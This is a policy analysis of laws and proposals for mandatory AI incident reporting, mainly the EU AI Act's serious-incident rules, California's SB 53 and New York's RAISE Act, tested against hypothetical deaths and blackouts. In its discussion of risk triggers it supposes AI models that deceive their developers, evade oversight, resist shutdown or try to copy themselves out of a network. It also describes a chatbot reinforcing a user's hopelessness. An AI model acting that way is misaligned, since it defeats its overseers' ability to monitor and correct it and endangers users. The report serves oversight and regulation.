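# Mandatory reporting of high-consequence AI incidents: what to cover, and what can pass

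## What an AI incident report is, and where the idea of a narrow duty came from

An AI incident report is a notice to an outside body, usually a government agency, that an AI system has caused harm or come close to it. Airlines, hospitals and medical device makers have long had to report their own accidents to such bodies. AI companies mostly have not, with some recent exceptions. China has required providers of generative AI to report illegal content since 2023, and the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 (a 2025 law on the most capable models) require some companies to report the most serious incidents.

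Mandatory reporting of high-consequence AI incidents is a proposal to make companies report a deliberately short list of incidents: deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure such as power or water supply, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) materials. Reporting lesser failures would be voluntary. Supporters argue that the duty is needed because governments now tend to learn of AI failures from the press, and that a legislature may pass a short list where it would reject a long one.

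### Incidents, near misses and hazards

There is no agreed definition of an AI incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes a progression from hazard to near miss to harm event. A hazard is a condition of the system, such as a flaw that lets users get working instructions for a nerve agent from a chatbot by disguising the request. If someone obtains the instructions but the police stop him before he makes anything, that is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. If he releases the agent, that is a harm event. Wei and Heim count near misses and harm events as incidents, but not hazards.

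Definitions differ on whether an incident requires actual harm. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "incident" for actual harm and "hazard" for potential harm. Experts and government delegates took more than 18 months to agree on this usage, according to *Name it to tame it*, an article on the OECD's website. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, also includes alleged harms and near-harms. Most laws start from the ordinary meaning, an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and vary in how many near misses they add.

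The choice of definition matters once a company can break the law by failing to report an incident. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), from the AI governance nonprofit The Future Society, describes how a definition can be too narrow to include early warnings or so broad that regulators are overwhelmed with unimportant reports. It also records disputes over whether to count deliberate misuse of a system that worked as intended, as in deepfake fraud, and diffuse effects, such as job losses that no single event caused. A short list of grave events settles the second dispute by leaving out mass unemployment. It also implies, perhaps unintentionally, that misuse can count, because someone who gets weapons advice from a chatbot is usually misusing a product that otherwise works.

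### What a report is for

The most urgent use of an incident report is to start the response. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants a reporting regime that would coordinate the response to major incidents where speed is critical, according to ITPro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system*. The regime would also be used to look for root causes and early signs of larger harms.

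Other fields have used incident reports for this second purpose, learning. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) describes how New York State used mandatory hospital reports to write new protocols against operating on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body. Such events fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. These numbers are small and cover only two years, so they illustrate how reporting can help but are weak evidence that it did.

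Reports also let a government hold a company to account. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10 percent, possibly because firms took more care when they expected to have to report a breach.

Learning and accountability conflict in incident reporting. People describe their mistakes more fully when they won't be punished, but a regulator that promises not to punish them gives up much of its ability to hold them accountable. Wei and Heim found that few systems achieve both goals. American aviation uses a separate system for each. Airlines must report certain accidents to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), while pilots and other staff can send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power over them. The NASA system has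 received more than two million reports since 1975. The proposal to require reports of the worst AI events and invite voluntary reports of the rest divides reporting in roughly the same way.

The Future Society warns that reporting duties without enforcement get incidents documented faster but don't prevent them. It also warns that regulators often lack the expertise to interpret what developers disclose or the authority to act on it.

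### The six parts of a reporting duty

Any law that compels reports has to settle six things.

- Who reports. The developer trains the model and the deployer puts it to use, and they are often different companies. A law may bind either or both, or only the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones.
- Which events. The condition that makes an event reportable is the trigger. A harm trigger needs a death, an outage or some other damage to have happened. A risk trigger needs only evidence of danger, such as the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) or a model that evades its developer's oversight.
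- How fast. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, a 2022 American law on hacking, sets 72 hours for a substantial incident and 24 hours for a ransom payment. Wei and Heim suggest a phased duty for grave AI incidents, with a short first notice and the findings of the investigation later.
- To whom. Regulators can punish. Technical agencies without that power tend to hear more.
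- With what confidentiality. The agency may publish the report, share it with other agencies or competitors after removing names, or keep it to itself.
- Under what penalty. A duty with no sanction for silence is close to a voluntary scheme.

Bills rarely give equal care to all six parts. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in 2026, would require notice to the Department of Commerce within seven days of discovery, PYMNTS reported. That recipient and deadline are easy to state, but defining which incidents are dangerous enough to report is harder. Wei and Heim's own framework has seven dimensions, which overlap heavily with these six parts. It adds the purpose of the system and what the recipient does with a report, and it does not treat the deadline as a separate dimension.

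Companies also warn one another outside any such duty. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response* describes the channels this industry body uses to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, and notes that the Forum has no part in mandatory incident reporting.

### Why public databases do not fill the gap

Two large public collections already track AI incidents. Sean McGregor, a machine-learning safety researcher, began the AI Incident Database in 2018 and opened it to the public in 2020. Members of the public submit news stories, and editors group them by incident. By September 2023, the database held 2,813 reports about 547 incidents. The OECD's monitor, launched in 2023, crawls the web for media coverage and classifies it.

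Both depend on a journalist having heard about the event. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) judge in *Message Incoming* that media reports are likely a small fraction of all incidents. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody knows the total number of incidents. Relying on media reports also makes trends hard to interpret. The OECD's count rose by almost 50 percent between April and October 2025, but the count alone doesn't show how much of the rise came from more harm and how much from more coverage.

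A bigger problem is that a news story about a teenager who died after months of talking to a chatbot will seldom establish which version of the model he was using, what the safety filters flagged, or whether the company had seen the same pattern in other accounts. The companies have logs that could show this. The Future Society notes that investigators often cannot tell which system was involved in an incident, how someone had modified it, or where else it is running. It adds that dangerous behaviour often appears first while a developer is using a new model internally, before release, when no reporter or customer would see it.

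Complaints also go to companies first. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81 percent of the time and a government agency 10 percent of the time. The poll covered consumer products in general, but there is little reason to expect chatbot users to be more likely to contact a government agency.

In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) looks back on eight years of hoping that companies would share what they know about incidents. He thinks they are better placed than anyone to catalogue incidents, and he blames liability law for their reluctance. A plaintiff needs to show harm, and a frank internal account of how a product hurt someone is the kind of document a plaintiff's lawyer would ask a court to make the company hand over. Companies therefore have a strong reason not to write down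 the failures they understand best.

Evidence from other industries suggests that far more incidents get reported when reporting is mandatory. Dixon and Frase compare two systems that covered New York hospitals over roughly the same period. The state's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system received 176 from the state. The two systems collected different ranges of events, so the ratio of more than sixty to one overstates the effect, but a large difference would probably remain after correcting for this. Dixon and Frase also note that American road-safety regulators investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems between 2016 and 2021, then recorded 522 in under two years after ordering manufacturers to report them. This comparison is weaker because investigating a crash takes much more work than logging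 a report, and because more such cars were on the road by then.

A duty on developers alone would still miss some information. Developers know how the model behaves, while deployers see what happens to the people using it. The Future Society observes that confidentiality clauses in contracts between the two typically stop each from seeing the other's data.

### From a voluntary hub to a short compulsory list

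The early American proposals were mostly for databases. In 2023 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science policy group, suggested one at the Department of Homeland Security, modelled in part on the federal record of aviation accidents (Virtualization Review, 2023). Castro (2024), in *Tracking AI Incidents and Vulnerabilities*, wanted Congress to make the new AI Safety Institute responsible for two databases, one for incidents and one for vulnerabilities.

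*Message Incoming*, which FAS published in June 2024, is the most developed plan of this kind. It proposes a voluntary national hub, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency that does not regulate AI companies. The hub would collect reports of both incidents and hazards in the OECD's sense, from biased image searches to crashes caused by trading systems to CBRN capabilities, because its designers wanted as much data as possible for later standards. To encourage companies to take part, the forms would require very little information but leave room for much more, and contributors could hide their identity from everyone except the hub's staff. Those who shared reports might also get earlier or fuller access to everyone else's. One of the four authors, David Robusto, works for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI),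 whose own memo, *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (Robusto, 2025), proposes the same hub.

The memo opens with the question of whether a laboratory that found a dangerous new capability in its model would tell the government or quietly patch it. The obvious weakness of a voluntary hub is that it leaves that decision to the laboratory.

In March 2024, Dixon and Frase, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, proposed a hybrid reporting system. Companies would have to report certain incidents and could volunteer others, and members of the public could report harms themselves. An independent board would investigate the worst cases, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for plane crashes. Dixon and Frase did not say which incidents companies should have to report. They wrote that keeping the duty proportionate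 would require a separate assessment of harms, scale and actors. They also suggested that a voluntary tier might reduce resistance to the mandatory one, a point later proposals rely on. A 2025 follow-up from CSET set out what a mandatory report should contain: the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data about the system, who was affected, and the circumstances.

The idea of limiting reports to grave events is older than the hybrid. In 2023 the federal National AI Advisory Committee recommended a pilot that would focus on the most concrete and severe cases, such as deaths, substantial injuries and national security risks, and send reports to existing regulators. Dixon and Frase objected that a general-purpose technology would produce incidents that fell under no existing regulator, and that a focus on tangible harm would leave out discrimination, which is common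 and can be just as damaging. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) narrows the scope to national security threats instead. It bases its case partly on how fast the danger was growing, citing the rise in OpenAI's rating of the CBRN risk from its own newest models from low to medium during 2024.

The Future Society proposed combining mandatory reporting of a narrow set of events with voluntary reporting of others. Its fullest list of these events appears in an interview in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (23 December 2025). Caroline Jeanmarie, the group's director of US AI governance, suggested mandatory reports for high-consequence events, including deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats related to CBRN materials. Voluntary reports could cover near misses and operational failures.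 Both kinds of report would go into a national database, so that a company investigating a failure could find out whether others had seen the same one.

The group's written recommendations, published in February 2026, have the same two tiers but a different list. They call for mandatory reporting of "severe incidents" and voluntary channels for near misses and early warnings. In one place they specify immediate reports of severe incidents and major accidents "that have already occurred". The recommendations came out of a closed session in London on 4 December 2025 with 36 experts from 12 countries, but The Future Society says they are not a consensus of the participants.

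That last phrase is hard to reconcile with the interview. Jeanmarie's list contains two triggers based on harm that has already occurred, a death and a blackout, and one based on risk, a CBRN threat, which on any ordinary reading has not yet hurt anyone. This third item may overlap with the near misses that she would leave voluntary. If a model gives a user real help towards a pathogen and nothing comes of it, the proposal leaves unclear whether that is a threat or a near miss, and a company's lawyers would want to know. The proposal is also mainly about which events to report. The interview includes no deadline, penalty or company size, and the written document covers enforcement and legal protection for firms that share information in more detail but does not turn them into a draft duty.

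### The case for a short list

The feasibility argument for a narrow duty is that if a law covers fewer events, companies have fewer reports to write and officials have fewer to read. Fewer businesses also have a reason to fight the bill, and the drafters can say more exactly which incidents companies must report.

The cost argument for a narrow duty is plausible, though nobody has estimated what one would cost. Croxton and colleagues estimate that their voluntary hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. They contrast it with the federal programme for mandatory cyber reports, which had $73.9 million in fiscal 2024 and has to write regulations as well as receive reports. A compulsory AI scheme would presumably cost more than a voluntary one of the same breadth, and shortening the list of reportable incidents is the obvious way to reduce that cost. Practice in other industries also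 supports a narrow duty. Wei and Heim found that mandates there generally apply to severe harm, and they warn against thresholds so low that reports overwhelm the system.

The idea that a narrower duty would meet less opposition has some support from a critic of broad ones. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Bloomberg Government that sweeping disclosure mandates can backfire, but also that a more focused approach to critical incidents was probably what was needed. McGregor's account of liability, however, suggests that a shorter list does not always weaken opposition. Companies face their largest lawsuits over deaths. A law confined to deaths would require few reports, but they would be the ones that company lawyers would least like to see on file. McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, because officials have decades of practice in collecting data on software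 vulnerabilities and the politics are easier. That duty is also narrow, but its events are chosen for how little resistance they provoke, and it would not cover a fatal conversation with a chatbot.

The short list should do best on clarity, and vague rules do cause problems. When American road-safety regulators were unclear about which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, some manufacturers denied that the defects existed or that they affected safety, according to research that Wei and Heim cite. Precise wording can fail too. Some state laws exempted encrypted data from breach notices, and Kesari found that companies then gave no notice even when thieves had also taken the encryption key.

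"Death" is a very clear trigger for a report, though it can be hard to decide whether the AI system contributed to it. "Threat" is much less clear. A company with hundreds of millions of users will see many questions about toxins and pathogens, nearly all of them from students, novelists and the curious. A law that makes CBRN threats reportable has to specify which of those conversations the company must send to the government.

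## Deaths, serious injuries and infrastructure disruption: duties that begin once harm is done

A harm trigger has three elements: the kind of harm, its size, and its causal link to the AI system. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 differ greatly on all three. The EU's definition covers many kinds of harm, sets no numerical threshold, and includes harm the system caused indirectly. SB 53 ties its harm conditions to a few specific events, such as the theft of a model's weights, and one of its triggers counts only harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage.

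### The EU's definition of a serious incident

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four results:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to someone's health
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" in the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights
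- serious harm to property or to the environment

The Act does not specify how much harm counts as serious. It required the European Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) came out almost two months late. Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* (2025), expected a final version to apply from August 2026. The draft is not binding and its wording may change, but it shows in detail how the Commission reads the definition.

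The threshold for harm to health is fairly low, as one night in hospital would meet it. The Commission borrows from EU guidance on medical devices and counts life-threatening illness or injury, temporary or permanent impairment of a bodily function, anything that puts a person in hospital or keeps them there longer, and psychological disease that stops someone from living a normal life.

For infrastructure, "serious" is also a low bar. A threat to life or the destruction of a key facility would meet it, but so would a disruption of social and economic activities, which describes almost any large power cut. "Irreversible" is a much higher bar. The Commission's examples are equipment that must be rebuilt or is not readily available, contaminated water or soil, records that cannot be reconstructed, and a rail junction or substation that would take years to replace. Most outages would not count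 as irreversible, because they end when an engineer restores the supply.

The other two results are harder to apply. The legislators left the word "serious" out of the item on fundamental rights, but the Commission effectively puts it back by counting only significant, large-scale interference, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity. The draft's test for property damage is muddled. Damage is serious if the object can no longer serve its purpose, and the cost is not decisive but should exceed 5 percent of the purchase price. A footnote adds scale and monetary value to the assessment. Without it, a ruined washing machine would count as a serious incident.

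To decide whether an AI incident "directly or indirectly" caused harm, the Commission proposes a but-for test. The incident is a cause if, without it, the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred, or probably would not have. This applies even when a human decision comes between the incident and the harm. For example, if a system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on it and gives the wrong treatment, the system has indirectly harmed the patient. The draft covers only uses that the developer intended and misuse that the developer could reasonably have foreseen.

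A separate provision, *Article 73* of the European Union's AI Act, requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report these incidents. A provider is roughly what this report calls a developer, and high-risk systems include those used in hiring, credit, policing and critical infrastructure. A provider must report once it has established a causal link or even the "reasonable likelihood" of one, and when someone has died, a suspicion is enough.

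Several exemptions then remove much of what the definition covers. For medical devices, the AI Act requires providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because medical device law already requires reports of deaths and injuries. Software that reads scans is usually a medical device, so the Commission's example of indirect harm would mostly fall outside Article 73. Article 73 does not apply to AI systems built into cars and aircraft.

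The exemption for infrastructure matters most here. The Commission reasons that other EU laws already require operators of power, water and transport networks to report disruptions, so only fundamental-rights incidents remain reportable under the AI Act. A&O Shearman interprets the draft the same way in *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025). Oddly, this means a provider must report a system that rations electricity by cutting off poor neighbourhoods, but not one that cuts off the whole region by mistake.

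The Act may not support an exemption this wide. In Article 73, the exemption depends on whether the provider itself has an equivalent duty to report under another EU law. A grid operator has one, but a software company that sells to it may not. The draft's exemption for the whole sector is also hard to reconcile with an earlier passage, which says providers should treat an irreversible disruption as a serious incident when they learn that a customer has reported it and that their AI system caused it.

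### Which EU duties apply now

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably binds nobody yet, because the European Union has postponed the rules on which systems are high-risk and what their providers must do. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) explains that the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed these rules (Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III) but kept the Act's general start date. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or power supply, and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

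The reporting duty in Article 73 probably does not apply yet. It covers only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not yet apply. Pinsent Masons, writing when the deal was still provisional, counted incident reporting among the high-risk rules that lawmakers planned to delay. But the delay does not name Article 73, which is in a different chapter, so the text is open to dispute and a cautious company might still report.

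The wait could be much longer for older systems. A system on the market before the new date generally comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A grid-control system installed in 2026 and never significantly redesigned could therefore stay outside the duty indefinitely. For systems meant for public authorities, however, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives a final date of 2 August 2030.

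The Omnibus also moved machinery to the list of products that are exempt from most of the Act, including Article 73. The Commission's draft had named machinery as a product that Article 73 would cover. For now, the AI Act would not require a report if an AI-controlled factory machine killed a worker. The Commission has to add AI requirements to machinery law by August 2028, and these could include incident reports.

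One EU duty already applies. Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the EU's equivalent of frontier models, must track and document serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office. The Act's obligations on developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, and the National Law Review confirms that the Omnibus did not delay them.

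Article 3(49) defines serious incidents for AI systems, meaning finished products, but this duty concerns the models inside them. The Commission's draft leaves model developers to be covered by a separate code of practice and another set of guidelines. So the EU's most detailed explanation of a serious incident was written for a duty that is probably not in force, and the duty that is in force takes its details from other documents.

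### California's three harm triggers

SB 53 applies only to developers of frontier models and requires them to report "critical safety incidents". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text in an online archive of AI laws, lists four kinds of incident. Three require harm, partly because legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. The fourth concerns models that deceive their developers and does not require harm.

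| Event | Harm required | Minimum size | Causal wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, changes to or theft of a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury | One person | "results in" |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | One person | "causing" |
| A catastrophic risk that materialises | Death or serious injury, or property damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | "materially contribute" |

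The first two triggers cover even minor injuries, such as a broken finger, but they are narrow because of the event that has to come first. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the developer has nothing to report under the first trigger. The same is true if the thieves use the model to empty bank accounts, because the trigger does not cover financial loss.

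The third trigger depends on the law's definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to harm above the threshold in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
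- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The law excludes risks from information publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model of the kind the law covers). It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm caused by a model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, notes that a fall in share prices doesn't count as lost property.

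Two parts of this are less precise than the numerical thresholds make them seem. First, the law makes harm from the "materialization" of a catastrophic risk reportable. The natural reading is that the risk has materialised only when more than 50 people are dead or seriously injured, or damage has passed $1 billion. But suppose someone uses a model's advice to release a nerve agent in a station, and 12 people die where hundreds easily could have. One could argue that a catastrophic risk materialised and happened to kill fewer people than expected. I expect company lawyers to prefer the first reading.

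Second, the law never defines "loss of control". Since this trigger has no size threshold, a great deal depends on the phrase.

### A death after months of conversation

Suppose a man with a history of depression talks to a general-purpose chatbot most nights for five months. The chatbot increasingly agrees with him that his situation is hopeless, and he takes his own life.

One death is enough harm to meet the EU's definition, but causation is harder to establish. Under the but-for test, the chatbot's replies caused his death if he would not have died as and when he did without them. The logs show what the chatbot wrote, but nobody can observe what he would have done without it. He was ill before he opened the account, and the conversations may have deepened his despair, kept him from calling a friend, or delayed his death by some weeks.

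Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They wrote eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tried them on ten cases, one of which was psychological harm from chatbots. They found that the but-for question could not be answered for a single interaction. The case met their criteria only after they grouped many interactions with a shared root cause and judged the harm as a whole. The test was modest, because it covered only ten cases and relied a good deal on personal judgement, and it tested their own criteria more than either law. The finding is still convincing, because medicine has the same difficulty. Researchers can show that a drug raises the rate of heart attacks but not that it caused a particular one.

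Article 73 handles this well by requiring providers to report a death as soon as they suspect a causal relationship. A company that reads the man's transcripts would not have to resolve the question before reporting. Unfortunately, Article 73 would probably not apply, because a chatbot for general conversation is unlikely to be a high-risk system, even after December 2027. The remaining duty is the one on developers of models with systemic risk, which applies only if the chatbot runs on such a model.

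The company could also dispute whether the man used the product in a foreseeable way. Millions of people confide in chatbots, so it would be difficult to call his reliance on one unexpected. The argument would be stronger if he had bypassed the safety filters by claiming to be writing a novel, though developers already know that users do this.

Causation hardly matters under SB 53, because nobody stole the model's weights and one death is far below the threshold for catastrophic risk. Fifty-one similar deaths in different towns would not reach that threshold either, because the harm has to come from a single incident. A conversation like this also doesn't fit any of the three kinds of conduct the law lists very well.

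A company that didn't report the death would probably be within the law, because the remaining trigger, loss of control, is unlikely to apply. If the developer had trained the chatbot never to encourage self-harm and it did so anyway, a lawyer for the family might argue that the developer had lost control of it. But that reading would make every harmful error a loss of control, and the legislature would have had little reason to list the other triggers.

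### A regional power outage

Suppose a heatwave strains a regional grid. The operator uses an AI agent, built on a frontier model, to decide how much power each line carries. The agent misreads a faulty sensor and switches off two lines. A protective device with the wrong settings disconnects a third, and an engineer dismisses the first alarm. Four hundred thousand homes lose power for nine hours, but nobody is hurt.

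An event can have many necessary causes. The agent passes the but-for test if the lights would have stayed on had it left the two lines alone, and the wrong settings and the dismissed alarm pass it too. The test is harder to apply if the grid would have failed an hour later anyway. The Commission's phrase "in its concrete form" helps, because a later outage that affected fewer homes would arguably be a different harm. California's "materially contribute" is probably even easier to satisfy, since a contribution can be material even when other causes would have been enough to produce the harm.

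The EU definition covers a serious disruption only if it is "irreversible". The power came back, so this outage does not qualify, even though it affected perhaps a million people. The Commission would want an initial report if the provider could not yet tell whether the damage was permanent, but nine hours later that would be clear.

Changing the facts shows which element matters in each law. The EU column below applies only the definition, not the exemption for infrastructure.

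| What happens | Serious incident in the EU? | Reportable harm under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Power returns after nine hours, nobody hurt | No, the disruption is reversible | No |
| The error destroys a substation that takes two years to replace | Yes | No, an error is not among the listed acts |
| The error leads to the deaths of two patients on home ventilators | Yes | Only if the error counts as loss of control |
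| The error leads to the deaths of 60 such patients | Yes | Still only if it counts as loss of control |
| A hacker has a model attack the grid without supervision, and 40 people die | Yes, if the misuse was foreseeable | No, too few casualties |
| The same attack kills 51 | Yes, if the misuse was foreseeable | Yes |

In the fourth row, sixty deaths exceed California's threshold, but the threshold only matters if the model was doing one of the three listed things, and an agent that simply makes a mistake is doing none of them. In the last two rows, the attack is clearly on the list, so the result depends on the size threshold. If the hacker had stolen the model's weights instead of using an ordinary account, the first trigger would apply and one injury would be enough.

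SB 53's alternative threshold of $1 billion in property loss would rarely cover outages, because most of the cost of a blackout is lost production and sales. The law counts intangible as well as tangible property, but a day's missed sales are not obviously lost property.

The agent's status under EU law is uncertain too. AI in the power supply is high-risk if it is a "safety component". Since the Omnibus, systems used only for purposes such as optimising performance or automation no longer qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A vendor could call this agent an optimisation tool, and a regulator could reply that blackouts endanger people on ventilators. The regulator seems to have the better argument, but the vendor decides first whether to report.

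The government would still hear about the blackout, because EU law on critical infrastructure requires operators to report significant disruptions, including potential and reversible ones. But the operator's report may include little about the agent. The operator knows that two lines lost power, while the developer is better placed to work out why the model relied on a broken sensor and whether the same model is running other grids.

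### What developers can see

The reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident under SB 53, and when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of it under Article 73. But harm usually happens where the developer cannot observe it. When the man in the first example dies, the company sees an account become inactive, as thousands do every day. It may learn of his death only when his family finds the conversations and hires a lawyer.

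A developer may see a user getting help with a weapon, or discover that someone has copied its weights, without learning whether anyone was hurt. The hospital or the police see the injury but know nothing about the model. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry". A reporting duty triggered by harm depends on someone knowing both facts, and often no single organisation does. The theft of weights is the clearest case, because a thief can run the model on his own computers, where the developer can't monitor it at all.

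Sometimes a developer sees the danger and the harm becomes public, but there is no causal link between the AI and the harm. One of the ten cases Gomez and colleagues examined was an allegation that OpenAI's systems had flagged a user's violent conversations, that the company did not alert the authorities, and that the user later carried out a school shooting. The case did not meet their criteria because the AI was a possible way to detect the attack, not a cause of it. That is a defensible reading of causation, but many people would want a government to know about such a case.

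The EU tries to close the gap by requiring deployers of high-risk systems to tell the provider about serious incidents. This would help with the blackout if the agent is high-risk, because the grid operator is a deployer. It would not help with the chatbot, because someone who uses an AI system privately is not a deployer under the Act. SB 53 has no equivalent duty for deployers, but it lets the public report incidents to the state. It also requires the largest developers to publish how they identify critical safety incidents, which gives those developers some reason to look for incidents.

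Experience in other industries suggests that the problem is manageable. Medical device makers are not in the operating theatre either, but Wei and Heim cite an estimate that these manufacturers file 90 percent of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database, under mandatory rules. They can do so because hospitals and doctors have established ways to tell them what went wrong. AI developers would need similar channels, but they have little reason to build them if the law requires them to report only what they happen to discover.

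### Why these are still the easiest categories

Even so, deaths and outages remain the best place to start a mandatory list, mainly because outsiders can check them. There is a certificate and sometimes an inquest after a death, and a record of when the power failed and how many homes it affected after a blackout. A regulator who reads about either in the news can ask a company why it filed no report. Breaches of fundamental rights are much harder to check. Gomez and colleagues point out that a developer would first have to identify every relevant obligation in EU law, decide what would breach each one, and find signs of a breach in its own data.

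Outages can also be defined by numerical thresholds. Convergence Analysis (2024) describes draft Chinese rules on cybersecurity incidents that would require a report when critical information infrastructure is down for more than 30 minutes, or when an incident affects the water, power, heating or transport of more than 100,000 people. EU rules for banks and other financial firms use similar measures, including disruptions of more than 24 hours. Any of these thresholds would cover the nine-hour blackout or come close. An operator could apply them the same day, whereas it could take weeks to establish that a disruption is "irreversible", and that criterion excludes most of the events people worry about.

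These categories are also easy to defend politically, because an AI company that objects has to explain why a death involving its product deserves less attention than one involving a pacemaker. A company can reasonably complain that it would have to report every rumour, but that complaint is about causation, which drafters can address separately.

The EU's rule for deaths is a sensible model because it requires a report on suspicion and leaves the full answer on causation to the investigation. The suspicion would need some basis, such as a transcript in which the chatbot discusses the method the user later chose. If a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, many will die every day of heart disease, accidents and old age, and those deaths don't need to be reported.

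## Dangerous capabilities and loss of control: duties that begin before harm

A harm trigger comes too late when a developer can see a danger well before anyone gets hurt. Legislators have therefore also written risk triggers, which require a report even if no one has been harmed. These cover five main kinds of event: the theft of a model's weights, expert-level help towards a CBRN weapon, a strong ability to carry out cyberattacks, a model that deceives its developer or resists shutdown, and a model that speeds up AI development by itself.

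### Why report an event with no victim

The reasons for reporting before harm occurs depend on the event. A developer cannot take back stolen weights, and whoever holds them can train the safeguards away, so a government can warn likely targets only between the theft and the first attack. When a model gives someone real help towards making a pathogen, the police may still be able to stop that person from finishing. Reporting that a model is very good at finding software flaws gives software owners time to fix them before attackers have an equally good model.

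Deception matters because developers judge a model's safety largely by watching its behavior, so a model that misleads them weakens all their other evidence. The case for reporting faster AI development is that rules and tests may go out of date before officials finish writing them. That is a good reason to keep a government informed about the pace of research, but it is less clear what officials would do in the week after such a report.

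In *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, the Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran gives the general argument for these triggers, which is that the United States has had no formal way to learn when something goes wrong with an advanced model. Gomez and colleagues offer a more exact test, which would justify reporting before harm when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and when no single organisation can see both the danger and the resulting harm. Theft of model weights probably meets all three conditions, but faster AI research does not obviously meet any of them, because nobody can yet say what harm would follow or how soon.

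Gomez and colleagues take their precedent from the World Health Organization, whose rules require countries to report even a single case of smallpox, SARS or certain new kinds of influenza. The comparison is imperfect because a case of disease means someone is already ill, while the duties discussed here begin before any harm.

Nuclear power is a closer match. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) describes American rules that require plants to report anything that could have disabled a backup cooling system, even if the plant never needed it. In 2024 a utility reported that a secondary containment structure, which limits the release of radiation after a meltdown, had not worked for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. Laboratories that work with genetically engineered organisms must also report an escape from containment,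 even if nobody came close to falling ill.

These rules work because engineers know what each safety system is for and can tell when it has failed. AI developers have few such safeguards, so drafters have had to describe the danger in words.

### "Increased risk" in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act

Two state bills used a general formula. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and later amended it. In their original forms, both listed four nearly identical kinds of incident:

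- a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request
- theft, escape, accidental release or malicious use of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorised use of a model (in SB 1047, only use that would cause or materially enable critical harm)

Under both bills, an incident had to be connected with a higher risk of "critical harm", but it did not have to injure anyone. The RAISE Act defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a CBRN weapon, or from a model that did something criminal without meaningful human intervention.

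SB 1047 covered an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm, while the RAISE Act covered one that gives "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk". Suppose a model tries to copy itself out of a company's network and a firewall stops it. The attempt did not increase the risk, because the weights stayed where they were and the model did not change, but it is good evidence that the risk was higher than the developer thought. The RAISE Act would probably have required a report, and SB 1047 might not have.

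The RAISE formula is therefore the better early warning, but it sets no baseline for "increased", which could mean higher than the day before, higher than for the previous model, or higher than the developer believed.

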